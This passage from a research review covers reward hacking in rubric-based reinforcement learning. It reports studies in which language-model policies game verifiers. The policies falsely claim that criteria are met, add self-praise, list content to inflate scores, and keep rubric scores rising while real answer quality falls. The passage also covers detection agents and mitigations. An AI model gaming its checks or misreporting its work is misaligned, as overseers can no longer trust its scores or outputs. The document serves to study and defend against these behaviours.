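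Researchers would also need to repeat the rewording tests after removing each category. The ablations in these five works measure accuracy, process quality or answer selection. None measures whether the reward is more sensitive to rewording without a category, so they don't show whether the categories reduced that sensitivity.

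## How policies game rubric rewards

A policy can raise its rubric score in two ways without improving its answers. It can write text that leads the verifier to credit criteria the answer does not meet. It can also meet the listed criteria while its answers get worse in ways the rubric does not cover. A more accurate verifier should help with the first problem but not the second.

### Regrading the answers with stronger models

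In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tried to separate these problems. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in separate runs on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The strong verifier costs much more to run, which is partly why developers often settle for weaker ones.

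Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. The panel used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training verifier but had no effect on the reward.

The main measure is the exploitation rate, which covers only criteria that the training verifier credits now but did not credit 25 steps earlier:

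exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose an answer newly earns credit for criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. If the whole panel rejects the criterion with weight 3 but only two members reject the one with weight 2, the rate is 3/10, or 30%, because only unanimous rejections count. This rule makes the estimate conservative.

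| Subject | Training verifier | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The starting rates probably reflect ordinary grading mistakes more than gaming. On the untrained policy's medical answers, 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts gave credit that most of the panel withheld. Those answers met only about a quarter of the rubric, so such mistakes would make up roughly a third of all credits. The increase from 39% to 65% is better evidence of gaming.

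The share of new credits that are mistaken could rise even if the verifier makes no more mistakes than before, because the policy has run out of easy improvements. Suppose one 25-step period brings 60 deserved new credits and 40 mistaken ones, and a later period brings 20 deserved and 40 mistaken. The mistaken share rises from 40% to 67%.

Other results, however, suggest that the weak verifier harmed training. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the verifier's score was highest at or near the end, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. The policy's HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain, though the paper says a quarter. The policy trained with the strong verifier peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Exploitation under GPT-4o-mini increased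 almost as much in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem was not limited to the smallest policy.

The panel also consists of language models, so it may share some of the verifiers' mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts, using macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally. The panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, and the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3. Because this gap is small, experts would probably have accepted some of the credits that count as exploitation. Each setup also had only one training run, though the results were in the same direction in both subjects.

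### How verifiers give credit for missing content

A language model sorted 53,447 mistaken credits from the four runs into three kinds. The table illustrates these kinds with invented criteria for a question about why ice floats.

| Kind of mistake | Share | Criterion | Text that earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says that ice is less dense than water and that hydrogen bonds hold its molecules farther apart | "Ice is less dense than water." |
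| Treating unstated content as stated | 34.6% | Says that water is densest at about 4 °C | "Lakes freeze from the top down." |
| Matching the topic loosely | 29.4% | Says that water expands by about 9% when it freezes | "Water changes volume when it freezes." |

In the first example, the verifier overlooks the hydrogen bonds. In the second, it infers the missing fact from a related one. In the third, it accepts a vague statement about the right subject in place of the specific claim.

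Verifiers accepted incomplete answers to compound criteria despite instructions to give credit only if every part was met. Treating unstated content as stated is probably the most serious mistake for a reward meant to train reasoning. A criterion such as "checks that x is not zero before dividing" is useless if the verifier gives credit for an unstated check because the result is right. Such a verifier would reward the miracle steps that the rubric should penalize.

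These kinds overlap. Answers that make the main claim but omit a required reason are classed as a subtype of unstated content, though they could equally count as meeting part of a compound criterion. They make up 16.6% of all cases, so reclassifying them would raise the share of partly met criteria from 36.0% to 52.6%.

The shares barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both verifiers, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes. The policy therefore seems to have produced more of the kinds of answer that verifiers already misjudged, rather than finding new ways to exploit them.

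Judging each criterion separately may not solve this. The verifiers normally gave all their verdicts on an answer in one response. When Mahmoud and colleagues had them judge each medical criterion on its own, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points. But that test used answers from older GPT-4 models, not from a policy trained against the verifier.

### Answers that vouch for themselves

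Some policies learn to add statements to their answers that tell the verifier the criteria have been met. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow detailed instructions. The reward was 1 if the verifier marked every criterion as met and 0 otherwise. In early runs, the policy's answers included remarks such as "all instructions are followed".

One prompt asked for an invitation to a four-year-old's dragon-themed party, with only five exclamation points. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf verifier wrote the invitation, miscounted its exclamation points, and then rewrote it in full several times, announcing each revision. A policy trained with a verifier fine-tuned on human verdicts wrote a single invitation without the commentary, but still broke the instruction by using ten exclamation points.

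Another prompt asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, such as mentioning a vegetable, and then repeated the full set. He et al. published such examples without measuring how often they occurred.

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem at the Chinese company Ant Group, where researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 rubrics. In the early stages, which covered only a few skills, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. Sudden jumps in reward then made further training ineffective. Relying on a single rubric encouraged exploitation, and adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains.

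A policy can replace its reasoning entirely with claims of success. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen policy to imitate science answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view, then trained it with rubric rewards. One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each state of a physical system, under a minimum-separation constraint. An excerpt from the policy's answer lists the parts of the derivation as if they were already there, gives the answer's length as at least 7,000 words, and states that it meets the rubric's criteria. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, gave the answer full marks, while an answer with actual equations, from a policy trained differently, scored 0.648.

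By step 600, a keyword search flagged claims of this kind in 75.2% of the first policy's answers and 1.7% of the second's. The researchers had the same verifier regrade the flagged answers, with instructions not to credit such claims alone. The first policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the flagged answers lost about 0.57 each on average. The flagged answers resemble the invented polished summary of the |x − 3| = 2x problem, which earned credit for naming steps without doing them.

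The extent of the problem may depend on the checkpoint, the policy's size or the grader. In the main comparison in *OPD Before RL*, GPT-4o-mini had to quote supporting text before giving credit for content. It still gave two policies trained the same way as the first scores of 0.682 and 0.815 on science questions.

### Planting a known bias in the verifier

In ordinary training, researchers don't know which of a verifier's biases a policy will exploit or when it will start. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which they plant the bias themselves. One language model scores an answer against its rubric, and another checks for a single planted feature:

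reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the feature is present

The four features are particular words, phrases of blessing, a fixed format and explicit self-praise. They stand in for preferences that policies have reportedly exploited in real systems. The researchers cite *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* among papers that reported length bias, self-praise, flattery and similar hacks.

They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. They defined the start of hacking as the step when the full reward had clearly diverged from the rubric score and the planted feature had become common in high-scoring answers. They measured the policy's performance on IFBench, a test of instruction following, after training on VerInstruct, and on HealthBench after training on HealthBench.

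| Training data | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Hacking began | Performance after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
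| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

The policy hacked the reward in six of the eight runs. In the other two, it never exploited the bias toward blessings on VerInstruct or the bias toward a fixed format on HealthBench.

The odds ratio divides the odds that a successful answer contains the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, using answers from the first 60 steps, before hacking began. If the ratio is above 1, rewarding successful answers also makes the feature more common. Wang and colleagues argue that this explains why policies found some biases earlier than others, and within each dataset, hacking did start later when the ratio was lower.

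Six runs are not enough to rule out other explanations. The researchers suspect that the policy didn't exploit the other two biases because the behaviors involved were too rare for it to discover in time. Rarity could also explain why self-praise started late. The odds ratio doesn't measure rarity, since a phrase has a ratio of 1 whether it appears in 20% of both good and bad answers or in 0.2% of both.

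After hacking began, use of the planted feature usually increased by at least 40% within 100 steps. The format bias spread more slowly, probably because the format was hard to produce. When the researchers directly asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the other three at least 95% of the time. The share of answers in the favored format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

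Self-praise took the longest to appear but lowered scores the most, leaving the policies 8.0 points worse on IFBench and 6.7 points worse on HealthBench than before training. A general benchmark could miss this decline. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5 and the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. The difference is small, but the judge may have favored the same style that the planted bias rewarded.

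Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. The agent sees the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the planted bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut is, and then narrows down when it appeared. Across the six runs, its best version was off from the reference step by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them from the slowly developing format bias. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation detected hacking in only three of the runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

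CHERRL is a simplified case because the bonus is large and depends on one feature. A real verifier's biases are probably weaker, less consistent and mixed together. CHERRL's rubric score also comes from a language model with its own unknown biases.

### Meeting the rubric with a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether higher rubric scores meant better answers by comparing the untrained medical policy with the one trained under the strong verifier. The three panel models judged both policies' answers to 500 prompts, once with the rubrics and once without. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't.

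The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward inclusion. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, carry 90.2% of the weight, while those that reward correct statements or the absence of something carry 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, such as a standard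 line about consulting a doctor, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer.

Suppose, for example, that a rubric lists ten facts worth 4 points each and gives another 4 points for making no incorrect statements. Adding a sentence with a 20% chance of stating a listed fact and a 10% chance of being wrong gains 0.8 points on average and loses at most 0.4. Once the answer contains one error, further errors don't lower the score. Answers probably often contained an error already, because the untrained policy earned only about 36% of the weight for correctness.

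Another test supports this account. When the untrained policy was given the medical rubrics, the panel scored its answers 0.75 on average. Without the rubrics, no checkpoint of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored above 0.38. The untrained policy could therefore already write most of what the rubrics required but couldn't predict which points they would include. Such a policy can raise its score by mentioning more points that the rubrics might include. Under the strong verifier, average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

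The evidence that this caused the decline in quality is only correlational, because nobody trained a second policy with the same facts in its rubrics but more weight on correctness and brevity. The rubrics also may not be responsible for the whole decline, because GPT-OSS-120B still made mistakes as the verifier during training. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, overall quality declined more than twice as much in medicine and about five times as much in science.

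The judges' instructions probably also made the result look worse. Judges had to pay special attention to false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also does not adjust for length. An answer with one or two errors gets 5 and one with three or four gets 3, so an answer with two errors that doubled in length at the same error rate would fall from 5 to 3.

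A separate analysis of claims suggests that this happened to some extent. As answers to a prompt met more inclusion criteria, they contained more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect didn't change (−0.01). The trained policy apparently made more mistakes because it made more claims. The extra mistakes are still bad for a patient, but the analysis doesn't show that individual claims became less reliable.

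The decline was much smaller on HealthBench prompts, where overall quality fell by 0.24 points and judges without the rubric preferred the untrained policy in about 57% of non-tied comparisons. A simple explanation is that these answers became only 67% longer. Mahmoud and colleagues instead connect the smaller decline with HealthBench's rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on correctness and absence. But the rubrics can't explain it, because the policy did not train on them and the rubric-free judges never saw them.

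The same comparison makes HealthBench scores weaker evidence of improvement. The policy trained with the strong verifier scored almost 50% higher on HealthBench after training, yet judges without the rubric slightly preferred the untrained policy's answers to HealthBench prompts.

Rubrics can also leave out honesty. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* includes a style rubric that rewards a plain, authentic voice and concrete sensory details but has no criterion for whether a story is true. Asked when it had felt most alive, the trained model described a moment on a windy mountain. Huang and colleagues present this as successful control of style, which is a fair description if the user wants fiction.

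### A stopping signal that needs no verifier

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers per prompt with the rubric in view. The researchers then measure how likely the policy would be to write the same answers with and without the rubric:

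gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The paper's self-internalization gap is the average without the rubric minus the average with it. If the averages are −1.1 and −0.8, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means that the policy's normal answers have become more like those it writes when it can see the rubric.

The gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97 within the four runs. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the gap was closest to zero partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The verifier's own score gave no reason to stop there. However, stopping at the right time would have helped only modestly. In the medical run, the panel's score would have been 0.38 instead of 0.36. A developer also can't recognize the peak until some time after it has passed.

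The gap can't reveal a bad rubric, because it compares the policy's normal answers with answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, yet the rubric-free judges rated the trained policy's answers lower than the untrained policy's.

### Old faults and new ones

Shan and Shao call rubric exploitation a novel form of reward hacking. *CARE* (2026) instead compares it to gaming a learned reward model and distinguishes flawed criteria from missing ones. Each view fits some of the behaviors in these experiments. One way to tell which view fits a behavior is to ask whether a verifier that made no mistakes would prevent it.

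| Behavior | Would a perfect verifier prevent it? | Earlier counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, blessings and favored words | Yes | Stock phrases that verifiers accept as correct answers |
| Discussing the topic without making the claim | Yes | Reward models that check whether a solution looks consistent |
| Skipping a step that the verifier fills in | Yes | Reward models that react weakly to missing steps |
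| Meeting half of a compound criterion | Yes | No exact one, since it requires criteria with several parts |
| Claiming to have met the criteria | Yes | Fluent but empty solutions that PRMs score highly |
| Listing everything a rubric might ask for | No, if each item is there | Length bias, but from a different cause |

Self-praise is a surface feature because deleting it leaves the argument unchanged. When it raises a rubric score, the reward still depends on surface features, now through the verdicts on individual criteria instead of an overall grade.

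Meeting only part of a compound criterion and claiming to meet a criterion without doing so are mostly new forms of an old exploit. Both depend on the rubric's wording, but they work because the grader, like older reward models, gives credit for reasoning that the response doesn't contain.

Listing is a more substantial change. Older reward models favored long answers by mistake, but with a rubric, every verdict on a long answer can be correct and the total score can still misrepresent the answer's quality. The closest precedent is an answer checker that gives full marks for cancelling the sixes in 16/64, because the result, 1/4, is correct. Fixing this requires changing the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs them before training, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of them at each training step.

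Rewording tests can't detect this fault because they change only an answer's wording, while extra facts also change its claims. A better test would add plausible but unnecessary statements, some of them false, to a fixed answer and check whether its rubric score rises.

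## Attempts to make structured rewards harder to game

A stronger verifier does not fix faults in the rubric, so researchers have also tried changing the criteria or how training uses them. Because gaming also raises the training score, a convincing test of these changes needs a grader and criteria that the policy did not train against.

### Scoring random subsets of the criteria

A rubric usually stays the same throughout training, and many of its criteria are generic. If "well-organized" appears in thousands of rubrics, a policy can satisfy it by opening every answer with a tidy list. To make such shortcuts less reliable, *Rubric Dropout* ignores a random share of each rubric's criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

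Dropout makes the reward for a single-criterion shortcut noisier without lowering its average relative to other answers. Suppose two answers would each score 4 points above their group's average under the full rubric. One gains all 4 points from a single criterion, while the other gains 1 point from each of four criteria. If training drops each criterion with 50% probability, both answers have an expected lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation of that lead is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The researchers suggest that this extra noise slows the learning of single-criterion shortcuts, though they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

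They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the policy's answers to new prompts from HealthBench-Hard (medicine) and ResearchQA (science), using the benchmarks' own rubrics. The table gives averages over steps 400–600 for the 8-billion-parameter policy. The gap is GPT-4o-mini's score minus Claude's.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, Claude's score | Medicine, gap | Science, Claude's score | Science, gap |
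|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropping half the criteria raised the score Claude gave the policy by about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. But GPT-4o-mini still scored it 38 points higher than Claude did in medicine and 30 points higher in science.

Dropout also slowed the decline in quality without preventing it. In science, Claude's score without dropout peaked at 67.5 and fell 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8 and fell 16.4 points by the same step. A developer who could recognize the peak would have gotten a better policy by stopping the run without dropout there than by training to the end with dropout. Every late answer from the science run without dropout reached the length limit, so truncation may explain part of its steeper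 fall.

Nearly all of these results come from single runs, and one repeated experiment shows how much they can vary. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2, 3.0 points above the run without dropout, but the other scored 23.1, which was no improvement. The science result for the larger policy is more convincing because both drop rates gave large gains.

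For the larger medical policy, drop rates between 20% and 50% raised the score by 0.4 to 2.0 points, while 60% lowered it by 0.5, probably because too few criteria remained to cover what makes a good answer. The researchers also tried a version of POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. It scored 27.0, below ordinary training. They suggest that these may be the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

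Dropping criteria independently can remove one criterion but leave a near-copy of it in place. If three criteria reward the same thing, a 50% drop rate removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. It scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the main comparisons, but the 2.8-point lead is over the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs with 4-billion-parameter models. The stronger run beat both Block Dropout runs of that size.

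This is fairly independent evidence, because Claude did not influence the reward and the test rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics. But Claude still graded against rubrics, so its scores could miss the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found with rubric-free judges.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Randomly dropping a defective criterion does not correct it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks rubrics for defects before training starts. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks.

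The RubricArmor method has a language model write an answer that should meet every criterion in a rubric while seriously failing the task. A verifier checks whether the answer gets full marks, and a judge that can't see the rubric checks whether the fault is real and serious. If both are true, the method revises the rubric until the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the valid criteria. This cycle runs up to seven times, but stops after three rounds without an accepted change. The same language model plays every role except the verifier's, so faults that it can't recognize will probably remain.

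Yang and colleagues first tested the rubrics on pairs of existing answers where the better one was known. Accuracy averaged 77.1% across nine test sets with the repaired rubrics and 70.1% with the original ones. It was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad. Concrete bad answers therefore seem to help, although the second variant also skipped the judge's check.

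Using a better model to write rubrics can help more than repairing them. On JudgeBench, where the better answer is the objectively correct one, repair raised the accuracy of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's rubrics from 62.1% to 73.6%. GLM-5.1's rubrics reached 85.4% without repair, and repair added only 0.9 points. Some of the weaker model's gain may come from working longer on each question and putting more of the solution into the rubric, as well as from closing loopholes.

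The researchers then used the rubrics to train three small Qwen policies on 2,000 user requests. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter policy.

| Rubrics used in training | AlpacaEval win rate, length-corrected | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Original | 30.2% | 29.6% |
| Repaired | 33.6% | 32.2% |

These tests did not use the training rubrics, but GPT-4.1 was the judge and GPT-4.1-mini was the training verifier. Models from the same family may share preferences, so the judge was only partly independent. Yang and colleagues describe the results as indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking. A more direct test would track the verifier's score and an independent score throughout training, to see whether repaired rubrics delay their divergence. The method also leaves the verifier unchanged, so a policy could still earn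 credit for praising itself or for steps it never stated.

### Updating the criteria as the policy changes

A rubric written before training can't cover every habit a policy will develop. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that adds criteria during training. A language model, o3-mini, compares pairs of answers and turns the differences it finds into new criteria.

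The researchers used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The policy scored higher than policies trained with fixed human-written rubrics or with a single overall grade. The test set was fixed and contained none of the new criteria. If anything, this favored the policy trained with fixed rubrics, because its training and test rubrics came from the same dataset. But the result is a rubric score, so it doesn't show whether the answers improved in ways the rubrics don't cover.

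*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses changing rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches for sources and writes long answers with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 uses search results to write criteria for most of the questions. During training, it also reads the model's answers and the sources the model found, and writes two kinds of new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful content that the existing rubric misses, while negative criteria penalize bad behavior, such as copying a source word for word to make citations look accurate. The system then removes any new criterion on which all the answers score the same, and keeps a limited number of those with the widest spread of scores.

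The model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6 after reinforcement learning. People had written or checked the benchmark rubrics, so this test is largely independent of the training rubrics. However, the 11.7-point gain reflects the whole training stage, which also included rewards for format, searching and citations. Measuring how much the changing rubrics contributed requires comparing this run with one that keeps the initial criteria throughout.

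Keeping the criteria whose scores vary most resembles POW3R, which did worse than ordinary training in the medical test. As with reward variance in general, scores can vary widely because some answers exploit flaws in the verifier. Replacing criteria frequently may limit this problem, because the model has less time to benefit from a shortcut.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

If a rubric gives all the best answers the same score, the policy can't learn which of them is better. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring errors among the highest-scoring answers cause most of the damage in training.

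The analysis considers training that maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's initial probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the factor for a reward of 1 is about 148 times that for a reward of 0.5. The policy therefore produces mostly answers with rewards near the top of the scale, and reward errors near the bottom have little effect.

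Suppose the true quality of the initial policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. With β = 0.1, their formula gives:

| Reward | Average quality after training |
|---|---|
| Ranks all answers correctly | 0.90 |
| Ranks the worse half in reverse | 0.90 |
| Ranks the better half in reverse | 0.60 |

The theorem assumes that equally good answers always get equal rewards, so it doesn't cover surface features, which can lead a reward model to score equally good answers differently. Surface features probably also do the most harm among high-scoring answers, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

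To improve how a rubric scores the best answers, Zhang and colleagues score answers from strong models and select the top two. GPT-4.1 then looks for differences between them and revises the rubric. In one medical example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot and each scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric, which included a requirement for urgent imaging, gave them 25 and 22 out of 27.

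The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics at different stages of refinement. In the medical runs below, GPT-4.1 determined the win rate by comparing the policy's answers with those of a stronger version of the model.

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair from a strong model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
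| Refined with four pairs from a strong model | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined with four pairs from various strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses, so the win rate partly measures how well the rubrics conveyed its preferences. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both to avoid disagreements between the rubric writer and the judge. HealthBench is more independent because physicians wrote its criteria, and it shows a similar improvement. In longer runs, policies trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined on both measures. The most refined rubrics delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

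The results only partly support the explanation that refinement works by improving accuracy among the best answers. Rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences between relatively good answers 40.3% of the time with the initial rubrics and 49.2% with rubrics refined using four pairs from one strong model. Agreement was slightly lower, at 47.9%, with rubrics refined using pairs from various models, although these rubrics trained the best policy. Ties counted as errors, so some of the increase may come from fewer ties rather than better judgments.

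Refinement could also encourage answers that list everything a rubric might require. The most common change to the medical rubrics, at 16.7%, was to require explicit statements, justifications or declarations. These requirements may distinguish two expert answers, but a weaker policy could learn to add such statements whether or not they are correct.

### Penalties for known tricks

Another fix is to penalize specific tricks, as DR Tulu does with its negative criteria and Moonshot does with its rules against opening with praise. According to *Rubric Dropout*, He et al., whose policy claimed to have followed all the instructions, used a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures. None of the training results described so far isolates the effect of such penalties.

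The expected penalty for a trick must exceed the reward the trick adds. If self-praise adds 0.5 to the score and the verifier detects it 60% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 0.83. The penalty also has no effect once every answer in a group uses the trick. If four answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and each loses 0.5 for self-praise, their advantages stay the same. A veto that reduced all four scores to 0 would give the policy nothing to learn from. Penalties therefore work best while a trick is uncommon, which is also when developers are least likely to have noticed it.

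A direct test would train two policies with the same rubric and add the penalties for only one of them. An independent grader would then count the tricks in both policies' answers. The grader would also judge each answer as a whole, because a policy might replace a penalized trick with one that has no penalty.

### Repairing the reward model instead

Developers can also try to fix the learned reward model. Process reward models (PRMs) have given high scores to flawed solutions and even to a stock opening sentence. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a PRM against a generator, a second model trained to produce errors that the PRM misses. The generator takes a correct step from a worked solution and tries to introduce an error. It receives a reward of 1 if the step is wrong but the PRM accepts it, 0 if the PRM catches the error, and −1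 if the step is still correct. The PRM receives 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one.

As the PRM improves, the generator has to produce subtler errors. In one problem about rolling a die, it miscounted the odd faces early in training, and later took a simple average of probabilities where the solution needed a weighted one.

A program labels an altered step as correct or incorrect by comparing its text, names, numbers, and order of operations with those in the reference solution. This avoids using another language model, but the program could label a valid alternative step as wrong because it differs from the reference. If so, the PRM could learn to prefer familiar solutions to equally valid alternatives.

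Juneja and colleagues used the PRM as a reward to train Gemma-3-12B with GRPO. They compared this reward with an outcome reward and with a PRM trained by an earlier method, ReST-MCTS. The table gives accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Reward in training | MATH-500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 76.8% | 43.2% | 35.6% |
| Correct final answer | 80.0% | 48.2% | 40.0% |
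| ReST-MCTS PRM | 83.0% | 51.6% | 43.2% |
| Adversarially trained PRM | 86.8% | 58.6% | 48.0% |

Accuracy doesn't depend on the PRM's scores, so this is independent evidence that the reward helped the policy solve problems, but it doesn't show that the policy's reasoning became sounder. The PRM also missed some solutions that used a theorem without meeting its conditions. Neglected preconditions were the most common flaw Mang and colleagues found in solutions with correct answers, so a policy might still learn to make these mistakes.

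The researchers also tested using the PRM to guide other models during problem-solving, without training them. They report an average lead of 3.4 points over the ReST-MCTS PRM, but weighting their benchmarks equally gives 2.3. For one model, Gemma-3-27B, the reported averages differ by 12.6 points, although the lead on individual benchmarks never exceeds 6.4. No weighting of those benchmarks could produce that difference, so the individual scores are more reliable than the averages.

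Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, changes the data used to train ordinary reward models. A language model identifies the attributes that make an answer good, then edits one attribute at a time. For example, if an answer divides the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16, the language model could edit it to cancel the sixes instead. The reward model learns to score the original above the edited version.

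Such edits can also change surface features, such as length. Crome therefore pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question, such as why ice floats, and trains the reward model to score them equally. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so their surface differences shouldn't affect the score. Unlike a penalty for a known trick, this method doesn't require developers to list the surface features in advance.

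A reward model could still give two irrelevant answers equally high scores, so this training may not teach it to notice when an answer doesn't address the question.

Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, and accuracy on its reasoning questions by up to 7.2%. It also made reward models more robust to the edits in reWordBench and improved best-of-N selection on GSM8K. These tests are reasonably independent of the reward model because they use preference labels or known answers. But none of them involves training a policy, so they don't show how well the reward model would resist gaming.

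### Comparing the two routes

*Chasing the Tail* also includes the closest comparison between rubrics and a learned reward model. For the medical task, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on GPT-4.1's preferences, then used it to train the same policy as in the rubric experiments.

| Reward in training | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the initial policy's answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
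| Reward model trained on a strong model's answers | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model trained on both | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Initial rubrics | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Most refined rubrics | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The initial rubrics gave a lower win rate than two of the three reward models and a HealthBench score similar to theirs. Only the refined rubrics clearly outperformed the reward models, so replacing a reward model with a rubric did not help by itself. Adding a strong model's answers to the reward model's training data raised the win rate by 3.9 points but left the HealthBench score almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned superficial features that a language model judge rates highly. The refined rubrics improved both measures, which suggests they captured more of what makes a medical answer good.

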